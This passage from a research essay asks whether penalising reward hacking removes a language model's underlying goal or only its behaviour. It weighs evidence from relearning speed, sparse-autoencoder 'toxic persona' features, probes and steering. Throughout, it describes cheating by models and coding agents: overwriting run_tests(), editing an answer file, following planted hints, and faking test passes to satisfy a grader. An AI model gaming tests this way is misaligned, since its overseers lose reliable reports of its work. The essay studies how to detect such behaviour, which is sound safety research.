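Retraining a model on examples of cheating will eventually teach it to cheat even if earlier training completely removed the goal, so the behavior's return is little evidence by itself that the goal survived. The speed of relearning is informative only when compared with how quickly a similar model that never cheated learns to do so.

The first row of the last table gives such a comparison. Surprisingly, the original model learned to misbehave faster than any of the repaired models relearned to. He and colleagues call the fine-tuning repair fragile, which is fair compared with PEARL, but even the model repaired that way was more resistant than the original, which had never been misaligned. If the old tendency had remained intact beneath the repair, we would expect it to return faster than a new one forms.

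This doesn't prove that the tendency was gone. The repaired models, unlike the original, had trained on safe advice, which could have made them harder to corrupt while leaving traces of the old tendency. To separate these effects, an experimenter could train the original model on the same safe advice before the insecure code. If the repaired models then relearned the tendency faster than this control learned it, something from their earlier training had survived.

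What survived might still be a skill, as in the coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained on flawed tests. To follow a planted hint, a model has to notice it, work out which option it names and bring its reasoning around to that option. A repaired model could still be able to do all this without being inclined to. Part of the rise to 35.5% may also be a return to the model's original behavior, since GPT-OSS-20B switched to the planted answer on 26.1% of questions before anyone had taught it to cheat.

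A tester can learn more by retraining the agent on one way of cheating and then testing it on another. For example, they could retrain the coding agent on a few examples of overwriting run_tests(), then offer it the answer file. If only the overwriting returns, the agent has relearned a technique. If it also starts editing the file, and does so sooner than a model that never cheated but had the same penalty training, something more general than the technique probably survived.

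Unrelated training avoids part of the problem because nothing in it teaches the behavior. After the 6,000 reasoning examples, hint-following roughly doubled in all three repaired versions of GPT-OSS-20B but stayed well below the original 26.1%. Harmful answers did not come back, and in the model repaired by fine-tuning on safe advice, they fell from 3.6% to 0.9%. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that later fine-tuning of tool-using agents can erase a planted behavior, leave part or all of it intact, or reroute it.

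A developer who releases a model's weights should care about a fast return whatever its cause, because users will train the model further. But without the right controls, a fast return is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence about goals.

### Comparing the model's internals

He and colleagues ran a small test of the reasoning behind the answers. For 30 questions with planted hints, a judge read only the reasoning and decided which answer it was heading toward. In the cheating model, a third of the correct final answers followed reasoning that had been heading toward the planted answer. After each method of repair, the share was 7% or less. This is evidence against the training having corrected only the final answer, but written reasoning can differ from what drives the answer.

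Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked at the activations themselves. They made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car repair. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They proceeded as follows:

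1. They ran the model on the same questions before and after the bad fine-tuning and measured how much each feature's average activity had changed.
2. They picked 1,000 features from those whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The most effective feature, called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers, so the feature does affect the behavior.

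Wang and colleagues then reversed the misalignment by training on harmless examples, and 200 were enough for a model trained on insecure code. The repair also made the toxic persona feature less active. But when they used health data to repair a model trained on insecure code, the feature's activity did not fall fully to its original level. A tester might take the remaining activity as a sign that the old tendency had survived.

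An internal difference could also be a harmless trace of the model's past. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) followed pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received 50,000 identical updates. Both networks in a pair ended up right about 98% of the time and disagreed on only 2.9% of predictions, but their internal representations had not converged. Since even these simple networks behaved almost the same while differing internally, we should expect a repaired language model to differ internally from the original somewhere, whatever its current goals.

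Finding a concept inside a model also doesn't show that the model is pursuing it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) located the directions in a model's activations that correspond to three concepts, then trained one version with a chance to reward hack and another without it. In both versions, all three directions stayed almost identical to the original model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction). A tester therefore couldn't distinguish the two versions by checking whether the directions were present. How strongly the model uses a direction in a particular attempt is a better clue.

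Even strong activity can have an innocent explanation. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models were prompted not to mention a concept. They avoided it in their answers, but probes could still detect it in their internal activity, with an average AUC of 0.86. Those models were following an instruction and had not been penalized in training, but a penalized agent could resemble them. If a probe detects the answer file while the agent leaves it alone, the agent may be tempted to use the file or may be reminding itself to stay away.

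A disappearing signal can also mislead. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information was still in the model, in a place the old probes couldn't detect. A tester who fits a probe for "planning to fake a pass" before the penalty and sees its signal disappear afterward must therefore fit a new probe to the penalized model before drawing any conclusion.

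The toxic persona feature may not apply to every misaligned model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt found that training a small adapter on insecure code activated a misaligned persona, while training all the weights on the same data did not. When they steered a model away from the persona while training all its weights, broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues repeatedly misaligned and repaired models, and found that internal signs reported in earlier work did not consistently track behavior. They also found that fast repair largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the training answers, so some apparently quick fixes may reflect superficial features of the data more than a change in what the model pursues.

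### What internal evidence can say about motive

Steering gives stronger evidence than detecting a feature, because it shows what happens when the feature changes. The toxic persona, though, is a kind of character rather than a goal. Knowing that a model is acting like a villain helps predict malicious answers, but it does not identify an outcome the model would seek by a new route. Being able to steer a repaired model back into misbehavior does not show that a goal survived either, because the same steering worked on the original GPT-4o. A tester would have to show that the repaired model needs less steering than the original did.

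Anthropic has reported findings that come closer to identifying a motive. According to Højmark and colleagues, probes on Claude Fable 5 showed that the model represents environments that are easy to exploit differently from those that are hard to exploit, and that this distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of its grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward. A model that acts to satisfy its grader should respond this way, but damage to its abilities could also lower its reward. In another Claude model, Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

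Ward and colleagues could intervene more decisively because they had confined flagged cheating to parameters that they could then delete. Testers can't delete an ordinarily trained model's goal to see what changes, because they don't know where it is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both behavioral and internal methods of detecting goals, and so far neither kind of method can be used to validate the other.

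### When the evidence disagrees

Conflicting results often mean that the tests measure different things. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats trained for 16 sessions pressed less once the food had lost its value, and rats trained for 31 sessions did not, which is the usual sign of a habit. But rats trained for only two or eight sessions also kept pressing. In a second test, the experimenters offered an unfamiliar lever next to the trained one. The heavily trained rats reliably distinguished between the levers and the beginners did not, which suggests that insensitivity to the food's value had at least two causes.

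The most serious disagreement for a developer occurs when the coding agent ignores every held-out route but edits the answer file after learning that the grader rewards any pass. The edit should count for more than the ignored routes, provided a copy trained on neutral documents still leaves the file alone and a model that never cheated doesn't respond in the same way. The edit shows that the agent will fake a pass under some conditions, however often it refuses under others. The tester should report that the agent's restraint depends on what it thinks is rewarded.

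If, instead, changing the agent's beliefs makes no difference but cheating returns after very little retraining, the agent most likely still knows how to cheat but currently has no tendency to do so. The tester can say that the penalty's effect is easy to reverse, but should only claim that a goal survived if retraining on one route to cheating also revives other routes faster than it does in the control.

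An internal difference with no matching behavior deserves even less weight. Suppose a feature remains slightly active, but the agent declines varied routes, doesn't respond to changed beliefs and relearns no faster than the control. The feature is then a reason to design another behavioral test. For example, the tester could look for the prompts that activate the feature most and offer a held-out route in those prompts.

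The opposite case, in which an agent takes a held-out route but a probe does not detect the goal, is easier to interpret. If the controls rule out permission, mistakes and other aims, the probe result does not show that training removed the goal. The probe may have been applied in the wrong place, and the agent has already faked a pass on an earlier test.
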